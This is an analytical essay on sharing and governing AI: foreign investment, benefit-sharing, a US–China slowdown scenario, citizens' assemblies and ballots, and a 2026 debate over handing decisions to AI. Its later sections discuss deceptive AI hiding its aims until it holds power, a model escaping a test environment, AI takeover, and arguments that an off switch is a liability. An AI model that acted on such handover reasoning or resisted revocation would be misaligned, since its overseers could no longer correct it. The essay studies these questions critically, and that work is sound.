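A foreign investor in AGI Corp would have to trust the United States not to take the company once it became immensely valuable. Britain's experience with the atomic bomb is a reason for doubt. Britain helped to develop the bomb under a wartime agreement that promised full cooperation after the war. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off by passing the McMahon Act, and the British had to build their own bomb at great expense.

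Bostrom argues that shares are safer than treaties. If Congress passes a law that conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts follow the newer law, and the other country has no remedy in those courts. But the Fifth Amendment guarantees compensation when the government takes property, and foreigners can also sue under it.

One of his own examples weakens the argument. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, and the government seized the land after miners found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled this an illegal taking and awarded the tribe $100 million, which it has refused because it wants the land. The Sioux had a constitutional remedy, but it came a century late, and investors in AGI might need one within weeks.

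Bostrom acknowledges that emergency laws let the government freeze foreigners' assets. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. China would have to expect a similar freeze in a war over Taiwan, which is when its stake in an American AI company would matter most.

He also suggests some physical protection. Several countries could each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular messages to the data centres, which would shut down if too few arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to cause a shutdown. The scheme is clever, but the American government would have to let foreigners switch off computers that its own army might depend on, and it could send engineers to remove the mechanism.

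Property law also protects only ownership, not access to the AI. The export controls of June 2026 barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models without affecting anyone's shares, so a Japanese investor kept the investment but could no longer use those models. Open investment can therefore give other countries a reasonable claim to the profits, at least in peacetime, but no secure right to use the AI.

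### Benefits without shares

Okolo, Reis and colleagues would share the benefits of AI directly. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, they worry that the present course could leave out billions of people. They combine three policies: redistributing the economic gains, helping countries acquire and use the technology, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Giving countries reliable access to AI can conflict with preventing its misuse. A hospital in Ghana might use a powerful biology model to develop vaccines, and someone else with the same model might use it to develop a pathogen. Ghana could use the model through a supervised service instead of having its own copy, but then the foreign owner could withdraw access.

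Fuso Nerini of the University of Oxford proposes using AI wealth to pay for environmental and development goals. His proposals include windfall taxes on extraordinary AI profits, according to the Environmental Change Institute's *AI wealth should contribute to environmental and development goals*. Most of those profits are made in the United States, so people in Kenya would benefit only if Congress sent the money abroad.

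### Plan A

Both the investment model and the benefit-sharing proposals leave the speed of AI development largely to whoever is building it. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes to change that in a detailed scenario called *AI 2040*. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race between companies would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes the alternative the group recommends, "Plan A."

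In the scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Countries prohibit the sudden acceleration that could happen if AI systems did most AI research. Thomas Larsen told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

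Companies would also have to publish all their AI research, so that governments could check what rivals are doing and dozens of companies around the world could catch up with the leaders. The countries would deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a term modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which a country that broke the deal would risk losing its data centres.

Plan A could spread the benefits of AI without giving anyone shares. If dozens of companies sold equally good AI, competition would push prices towards costs, and the gains would go mostly to users. A small business in Peru would benefit from cheaper AI, though it would have no vote on what the companies built. Investors in today's leading AI companies would lose much of the advantage they paid for, so Plan A fails Bostrom's test that a proposal should suit the people already in power. Kokotajlo's group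 would answer that those people also risk losing control of their own AI.

Publishing how to build the best systems means that a secret project needs only enough chips to overtake the rest, so the plan depends heavily on finding hidden data centres. It improves on the Baruch Plan by asking both powers to open up and slow down together. But America would still give up a lead, as it would have in 1946, and the deal in the scenario comes "only in the nick of time".

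### The Manchester Compact

Governments are discussing more modest proposals. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI must serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

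The guardrails concern control and do not mention ownership or income, which is normal for the G20. The Bennett School (2025) found that the group's documents covered worker protection and access to education but largely did not examine the concentration of ownership or the distribution of profits. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 produced in September 2026 under the American presidency, focused on productivity, factories and small businesses.

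Keeping money out of the compact may make agreement easier, since no company has to hand over shares. It also means Britain has little to offer a country that expects to gain nothing from AI. Burnham has at least offered other governments the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which can test models that most governments could not test alone.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Neither is certain to accept outside checks. President Trump boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, where India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI. The Trump administration had already rejected centralised international control of AI, according to Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*.

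Burnham's central principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The United States and China could both accept this because it leaves open which humans would have control. Independent checks would be harder for them to accept, since foreign experts might have to examine their most valuable models. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, but G20 agreements are not legally binding.

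## What citizens' panels, company consultations and ballots have decided

Governments would negotiate a compact like Burnham's on their citizens' behalf. Companies, universities and the state of California have asked ordinary people directly what they want from AI, but have usually been free to ignore the answers. Voters had more power in November 2026, when dozens of American communities held ballots on restricting data centres.

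### The Democracy Levels

The Democracy Levels, a scale by Ovadya and colleagues, measure how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. The scale could be used, for example, to assess an AI company that sets up a citizens' panel to consider how far its chatbot may go in trying to persuade people.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes the rules without a panel |
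| 1 | The panel makes recommendations, and the company uses them as it likes |
| 2 | The panel writes finished rules, which take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure it fixed in advance |
| 3 | The panel's rules bind the company if they are feasible and within the panel's remit |
| 4 | A condition set in advance, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically starts a binding process |
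| 5 | A democratic system of checks and balances also decides when and how to hold these processes |

Level 1 is democratic input. At Level 2, the company can still refuse, but it must do so openly and by its own rules. Democratic control begins at Level 3.

A higher level is not always better, because a badly informed panel could bind a company to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to commit itself, and public trust. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding rulings on individual posts, which puts it at Level 4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. The board's broader policy advice reaches only Level 1.

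They argue that the case for handing over a decision is strongest when the decision has large effects on outsiders who cannot easily opt out. Releasing a far more capable model would be such a decision.

### The experiments of 2023

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public about rules for AI. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not bind it, at least at first. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the grants, but that the programme never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

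*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to write whole policies from public input. Americans answered questions about how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars, and rated one another's answers. Software picked out points that different groups supported, and GPT-4 turned these into draft clauses. Experts and members of the public revised the clauses before a final vote. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. Between 75 and 81 percent of participants supported the resulting policies, with at least 70 percent support in every demographic group measured. Andrew Konya works for Remesh, which makes software for such dialogues, so he has an interest in their success.

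Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a model on a list of principles that about 1,000 Americans helped to write. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, then learned to prefer answers that fit them.

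Polis sorts people into groups whose members vote alike and looks for statements that do well in every group. Roughly speaking, it scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it, so a group of 200 people counts as much as a group of 800.

| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
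| A | 98% | 30% | 84% | 0.29 |
| B | 85% | 80% | 84% | 0.68 |

The statements are equally popular overall, but B has a much higher score because the minority likes it too.

Researchers merged duplicate statements from the public, reworded them for training, and compared the resulting model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories. This improvement came from the wording of the principles, which Anthropic's staff could also have written, so the public's authorship mattered mainly for legitimacy. Landemore, however, takes the result as evidence that public input can make a model better.

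Anthropic later used one of the public's principles, about disability rights, to train a released Claude model. Ovadya and colleagues describe the experiment as a step from Level 0 to Level 1. According to Landemore, Anthropic went back to a small internal team for Claude's new constitution of January 2026, with advice from the model and a few outside experts.

### Consulting users around the world

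OpenAI tried again with *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged how its models should behave in difficult cases. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour. People agreed with the rulebook about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

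The 80 percent figure may be misleadingly high. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. People who share those preferences would then agree with its rankings partly because of that training.

Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. The exercise was Level 1 and involved no deliberation, since people judged the answers individually.

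Consultations can now reach many more people. Landemore reports that in one week in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI. The Collective Intelligence Project runs regular surveys called Global Dialogues. In the ninth, which involved 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. The survey averaged 16 people per country, too few to represent any one country, and the organisers say it is not a nationally representative poll.

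### Assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly gives a small group several days to learn about an issue and write proposals. The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss federal university in Lausanne, held one for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to the Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 replies. Of those who replied, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery.

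The members questioned experts and politicians, chose five main issues and agreed on 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The proposals were advisory, which is again Level 1. In a closing survey, 39 members reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before.

A deliberative poll measures such changes more carefully. Organisers survey a representative sample, give people balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. They can also survey a control group that does not take part, because news may change people's minds between surveys. If support for a rule rises from 40 to 55 percent among participants and from 40 to 45 percent in the control group, deliberation probably explains 10 of the 15 points.

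According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, participants in a deliberative poll with a control group became more supportive of using AI in refugee placement, a welfare-to-work programme and parole after learning about the details. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* put the proposals in Colorado's AI law to 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The law concerns algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing. With 52 Coloradans, a result of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points.

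The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies on a forum in November 2025, described in *People Shaping AI*. In it, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for a user. Participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent acts.

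In a separate forum with Meta, 300 Americans and 250 Indians considered who should set the rules for AI wearables, such as smart glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that Americans wanted individuals to decide how wearables are used in public places, while Indians slightly preferred the government to decide. A worldwide panel would have to settle that disagreement before it could agree on much else. Both forums informed companies without binding them, so they belong at Level 1.

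California opened its own consultation, Engaged California, to every resident in May 2026. The state asked how AI might affect jobs and work and closed the questionnaire on July 2, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). It then held small online discussions with people chosen by lottery from respondents who wanted to continue, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*.

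*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and setting rules for safe use. The state had asked about work, but none of the three is mainly about jobs. People can evidently change the subject if the organisers let them suggest their own ideas. The report will "help guide" policy, so it is also at Level 1.

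*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that some governments may have to give reasons for rejecting an assembly's recommendations. This is still weaker than Level 2, because a recommendation does not take effect if officials do nothing. Ordinary invitations to comment often achieve less. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States asked citizens about AI risks, and found that policymakers were not listening or responding to them.

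### Where the public could decide

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision, to identify the stages of AI development at which a collective decision is possible. The public could help decide whether to use AI for a purpose at all, which data to collect and how to label it, what type of model to build, and what goals to train it for. Later, the public could help choose the model's values during fine-tuning, judge whether it is ready for release, and set principles for its behaviour in use.

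Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments both concerned fine-tuning, by which point the companies had made most of the earlier choices. The poll on refugees, welfare and parole concerned the first stage, deciding whether to use AI at all.

Each stage needs a suitable voting method. Suppose five groups must set the largest acceptable gap between a hiring system's error rates for men and women. They propose 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 percentage points, which gives an average of 4.2 and a median of 3. If the last group exaggerates by asking for 50, the average rises to 12.2 but the median stays at 3. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based methods for this reason.

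They also propose tests of whether a system responds properly to the people it consults. Nobody should get a worse result by taking part, and the system should not give an answer if a majority prefers another possible answer. Equal treatment is too weak a test by itself, because a company could pass it by ignoring everybody.

An auditor could run the system with and without the public's input and count how often a majority prefers the answer given without it. This would expose a sham consultation but would not make the company change anything. Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer out of their list of stakeholders because the developer ultimately decides what the system does.

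### The data-centre ballots of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents of the data centres worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

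A binding vote is at Level 3 or above. It comes close to Level 4 if residents can force it by collecting signatures, because officials cannot then avoid the vote by choosing not to consult anyone.

But these voters could decide only what companies may build in their area. They did not vote on who should own the data centres, what models should run there, who should receive the profits or whether to train more powerful systems. A company that loses a vote can try elsewhere, and the United States has more than 35,000 municipalities and townships. Refusals would affect AI development only if they became common in places with enough electricity and land for data centres.

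The power to refuse also lets a town bargain. A developer might offer to cut residents' electricity bills in return for their votes. That would share some of AI's benefits, but only with people who happen to live near a good site.

The ballots also did not require anyone to deliberate. Ireland has combined deliberation with a binding vote. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens recommended changing the country's ban on abortion, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters chose to repeal it in a referendum. An Irish parliamentary committee has now recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent one.

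### Who takes part and who asks the questions

People who volunteer for four days of discussion differ from the wider public. In Switzerland, 49 percent of the volunteers had a university-level education and 7 percent were on the political right, compared with 44 percent and 11 percent of everyone who answered the questionnaire. After the lottery, 38 percent of the final panel had a university-level education and 8 percent were on the right. The lottery could correct only for traits that the organisers had measured, and people with a strong interest in AI were probably still overrepresented.

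Small panels can also miss people with minority views. If 5 percent of the population holds a certain view, a random panel of 40 has a 13 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. Online consultations can be much larger, but they can still exclude people. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and a consultation through chatbots would leave out people who do not use chatbots.

Landemore would accept this flaw at first. She proposes a quick global consultation through the companies' chatbots, then online discussions between people, and finally citizens' assemblies and referendums around the world. She notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. But American women waited more than 130 years after the Constitution took effect for a guaranteed right to vote, and with AI, such a slow correction may come too late.

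Whoever pays for a consultation can also influence the result. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes deliberative polling as collecting considered opinions on a limited set of options, which somebody has to choose. OpenAI selected the prompts for its own consultation. In Switzerland, a professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the assembly's introductory lecture, and the assembly then asked for long-term funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example.

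The Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and they may simply have found the case for research convincing. A control group would not show whether the briefing was biased, because a biased briefing changes opinions just as a fair one does. Having outsiders check the materials, as Stanford did for its forum on AI agents, helps more. California's bill AB 2103 has the leaders of the two legislative houses and a state cabinet secretary choose the topic, and gives outside funders no say in it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Politicians could therefore still skew the agenda, although companies would be kept from doing so.

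AI can introduce its own bias when it summarises what people said. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 leading models with a survey of 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

### Majorities and minorities

Masley worries in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that people will use the language of democracy to impose one way of life on everyone. He imagines a town that votes on every new building. If 80 percent of residents are Catholic and 10 percent are Muslim, the Muslims may never get permission for a mosque. He sees a similar danger in campaigns against data centres, because opponents often talk as if nobody wanted chatbots, when about a quarter of Americans say they use them daily.

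Masley is right that a town vote on a data centre leaves out users who live elsewhere. But residents have a stronger claim to decide about noise and water in their town than about their neighbours' religion. Constitutional rights can protect a mosque without giving every data centre a right to be built. Masley also accepts public control over AI's larger dangers, including concentrated power.

Polis's scoring method also protects minorities, because it favours statements that every large group already likes, such as a demand for honest answers. But a proposal to take half of AI companies' shares would score badly if one group consisted mainly of shareholders, even if most people wanted it. This kind of scoring is therefore better suited to setting rules for a chatbot's behaviour than to dividing wealth.

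Companies may find it hard to give power to people whose views their staff dislike. Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, on the ethics board that Google announced in 2019. One member was the president of a conservative think tank, and her past remarks about gay and transgender people led to protests. The board collapsed within about a week, even though it had no legal power to block anything.

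### Knowledge and speed

Before the Swiss assembly, 53 percent of survey respondents said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI. Deliberation can teach people enough to weigh a policy's aims, but four days of it will not qualify them to diagnose why a model escaped from its test environment. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that assemblies set values and acceptable risks beforehand, and judge afterwards whether officials respected them. Experts would investigate incidents, and officials would respond to emergencies within limits that an assembly had helped set.

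Rules set in advance by an assembly would have been useful in June 2026, when Anthropic had to disable Fable within hours. An assembly could have decided months earlier what evidence the government needed and how soon the government had to publish its reasons, though none could have met in time once the events began.

Many decisions about AI are less urgent. Konya and colleagues needed two weeks to produce a policy, and California took about five months from its first question to its report. Ovadya and colleagues respond to the complaint that democratic processes are slow by arguing that better methods can make them faster. A company that has time to ask the public for advice usually has time to follow it, so urgency is also a poor excuse for Level 1.

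### Ownership, profits and AGI

None of these exercises asked participants to decide who should own AI companies, how to divide their profits or whether to build AGI. Pollsters have asked Americans about public shareholding, but without having them deliberate first. The Swiss assembly came closest on profits with its proposed levy, an idea that came from the members themselves. The Swiss survey touched on control by asking who should have the main responsibility for governing AI. The Swiss government came first with 31 percent, and technology companies got 6 percent.

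Companies may avoid these questions because the answers could do them great harm. A panel that changes how a chatbot discusses politics poses little risk to its sponsor. Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide first whether anyone should pursue AGI, and a company whose business depends on AGI is unlikely to offer a binding vote on that.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a global citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models, and Altman and Musk agreed. Landemore and Tang doubt that this is enough, because each company and country fears that the others will race ahead. They think the problem is mainly a lack of trust, and that an assembly independent of companies and governments could help to build trust.

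Suppose two labs each get a payoff of 10 if both slow down. A lab that races gets 6 whatever the other does, and a lab that slows down alone gets 0. Slowing down is the better choice for a lab that thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to slow down too. An assembly could raise that confidence by setting a pace that both labs publicly accept, though inspectors would still have to check for secret training runs.

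The plan fails if a lab gains more from winning than from a shared slowdown. If its payoff from racing while its rival held back were 12, the lab would race even if it trusted the rival to slow down. Altman's October remark to his staff about not falling behind is consistent with either version of the payoffs.

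## The dispute of November 2026 over handing decisions to AI

People would keep control over AI whether it went to a citizens' assembly, a public commission or a company's founders. In November 2026, AI executives and writers argued publicly about whether people should keep that control or hand it to AI. Both sides call the idea of handing it over "handoverism".

The essayist Scott Alexander defined handoverism in October. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), he distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if that harms humans. Handoverists put human interests first, but think the best way to serve them may be to give power to aligned AIs, meaning AIs that reliably pursue what people want. Alexander finds this plausible and describes five versions. In the one he calls "God", people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

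### What Axios reported and what people said

On November 11, Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer who had just moved to San Francisco, published an essay against the idea, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). The essay quotes an employee of a big AI lab who thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and expected an AI, he hoped a benevolent one, to rule everyone. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of AI safety people outside the labs, and a larger share of the labs' core staff, accept some form of handoverism. Her estimate is an impression from conversations after three weeks in the city, not the result of a survey.

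Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described the same resignation in a lecture at Harvard in October. He called it a "silent consensus" that people share because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a published version of the lecture, Ball notes that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

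On November 25, Axios presented the disagreement as one between companies. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills did not say how many employees hold the view, so the report is weak evidence about the company as a whole.

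Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and at a *New York Times* conference he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Mills noted the critics had not named Anthropic.

Amodei answered Axios the same day in a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared AI rule to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He opposed letting AI govern society but thought it was often desirable for AI to do a whole task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its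 report.

Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*). The accusation is largely fair, since all these companies sell AI that does more and more work unsupervised. But Amodei also had a commercial motive, because Anthropic had gone public the week before and a reputation for wanting machines to rule would be unlikely to help its share price.

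Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out. Mills had listed several. In February, Amodei said society would want to "turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. In an essay from the same year, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. He has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

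Readers disagree about whether to believe Dario Amodei's denial that he supports handing decisions to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a 2023 Anthropic slide imagining a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubts that the company fully approved it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

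### Tasks, offices and the power to revoke

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for very different arrangements. Someone who lets an AI drive them to the airport has delegated a task. They chose the destination, they can take a taxi next time, and a regulator can withdraw the car's licence. Nearly everyone also agrees that success means fewer crashes. If AI drivers crash half as often as people do, there is no safety reason to insist on a human driver.

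Setting a benefit rate is the work of a public office. Suppose a legislature lets an AI set the level of a guaranteed minimum income each year. Raising it from $24,000 to $26,000 would help poor families at taxpayers' expense, and no performance measure, such as a crash rate, can settle how much each group's interests should count. Legislatures already delegate part of this work. American Social Security payments have risen automatically with prices since 1975, but Congress wrote the formula and can change it. An AI could have more discretion than a formula and still leave voters in control if the legislature set its goal, the AI published its reasons, and its appointment expired after, say, two years. Voters would lose much more control if the AI also chose the goal.

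A constitutional amendment illustrates what it would mean to give up the power to revoke an AI's authority. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Americans could use this procedure to give an AI sole power over all later amendments. That decision would be as democratic as any other amendment, but voters who regretted it could reverse it only if the AI agreed. Some constitutions already put a few rules beyond amendment, as Germany's does with human dignity. Those rules limit what a ruler may do, while this amendment would make the AI the ruler by giving it control of the constitution.

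Amodei's examples of cars, drugs and software are tasks. His 2024 essay also describes an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward. That role is much closer to a public office, and it would affect far more people than setting a benefit rate. In the remarks Mills quotes, Amodei never proposes making such an arrangement irrevocable, so he can consistently deny wanting to surrender control. But his distinction between tasks and government does not settle how much of a minister's work an AI should do under human supervision.

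### The case for a handover

The best argument for a handover is that AI may make better decisions than people. If AI could prevent disasters and cure diseases more reliably than any person, people who refused to let it would be choosing avoidable deaths. Mills reports that supporters cite self-driving cars. The argument is strong for tasks with a clear measure of success and weaker for setting a benefit rate, where people disagree about what makes one decision better than another.

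An AI might also be less corrupt, because it has no relatives to enrich and need not fear losing an election. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, partly because humans evolved in conditions that often rewarded selfishness. Forethought is not very confident of this, and adds that training AI to do profitable work could make it less nice. The paper also compares AI takeover with human takeover, so it gives a reason to prefer a decent AI to a dictator, but not to a working democracy with courts and elections.

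In June, Forethought also published an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog that favours handing most high-stakes decisions to tested AIs that reflect carefully on ethics. He fears that AIs that merely obey us would lock in the moral beliefs of the 21st century. Past generations accepted slavery, and ours is probably wrong about something too. But many past moral errors ended because their victims and other opponents gained enough power to force a change. Under an irrevocable AI government, people who discovered a new error could correct it only if the AI agreed with them.

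Competition gives even people who dislike handing decisions to AI a reason to do it. A company whose managers spend a week on a decision will lose to one whose AI makes it in seconds. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that avoiding deference to AI will become infeasible for more and more decisions, and that people will lose the ability to control sufficiently capable systems anyway. It discusses letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. It argues that if people do this, they should start with AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires.

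Companies and armies do face competitive pressure, but a benefits agency has no competitor that could take its claimants, and a country can spend years amending its constitution without going bankrupt. Competition therefore largely explains why people will delegate tasks, but it is a poor reason to give up control of the state, except where a country faces a military rival and has no time to deliberate.

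### The case against

All of this assumes that the AI has good values, and Teslo asks how anyone could establish that. An AI with hidden aims would have a strong reason to behave well until it had power. Good behaviour under supervision is also limited evidence about how an AI would behave once nobody could correct it.

Handing decisions to AI is much more dangerous if people can't reverse it. Suppose, with invented scores, that rule by a good AI is worth 100, rule by people 60 and rule by a bad AI 0, and that people put the probability that the AI is good at *p*. If they keep the power to remove the AI, they have a 50 percent chance of removing a bad one in time, but also a chance *r* of removing a good one by mistake. On average, keeping this power gains 0.5 × 60 × (1 − *p*) from removing a bad AI and loses 40*pr* from removing a good one, so it is worth keeping if *r* is below 0.75(1 −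 *p*)/*p*.

| Confidence that the AI is good | Keep the power to revoke if the chance of a mistaken removal is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 0.8% |

Someone who is 99 percent sure that an AI is good will see the off switch as a liability, because a foolish majority or an ambitious general might use it on that AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how sure anyone can be. Nobody currently has good grounds for being 99 percent sure. If better tests ever justified that confidence, the argument for keeping the off switch would be much weaker.

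The objection from consent would remain. Lazar and Pascal's demand for public approval before anyone builds AGI applies even more strongly to letting it rule. Williams calls a handover extremely unpopular with the public. The Global Dialogues survey found some respondents willing to prefer AI's decisions to those of elected representatives, but that may mostly reflect their opinion of those representatives. Even a real majority could not consent for people not yet born, who would never get a vote.

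Opponents also value self-government for its own sake. Teslo imagines people as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. Most adults would refuse a wise guardian who made every choice for them, even if they might live longer and earn more with one. The scores above don't include the value of self-government itself, so anyone who cares about it should give human rule more than 60. But that value has limits. If human rule were very likely to end in nuclear war, for example, many people would reasonably choose AI rule.

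### Losing control without deciding to

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control through a long series of ordinary decisions, without ever voting for a handover and without any AI rebelling or seizing power. Like Drago and Laine, they think rulers who no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and they apply the same reasoning to economies and cultures. Losses in one area also cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and governments that no longer depend on workers' taxes have less reason to resist.

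Suppose a city has 50 officials who decide benefit claims. It gives them an AI that drafts each decision, and in the first year they overrule one draft in ten. As the AI improves, they overrule one in a hundred, so the city keeps only two of them to sign the drafts. Five years later, the council still has the legal right to switch the AI off, but nobody is left who could decide the claims without it. The council never voted to give up its power to take these decisions back, and each step saved money.

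AI developers are also handing work to AI. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90 percent of its codebase in September and was speeding up work on the next model. Anthropic could go back to human programmers, but it would fall far behind. Individuals are handing over work too. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who prompted Claude for a couple of days and got a world-record automated run of a video game he had never run himself. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will still understand finance, politics or science.

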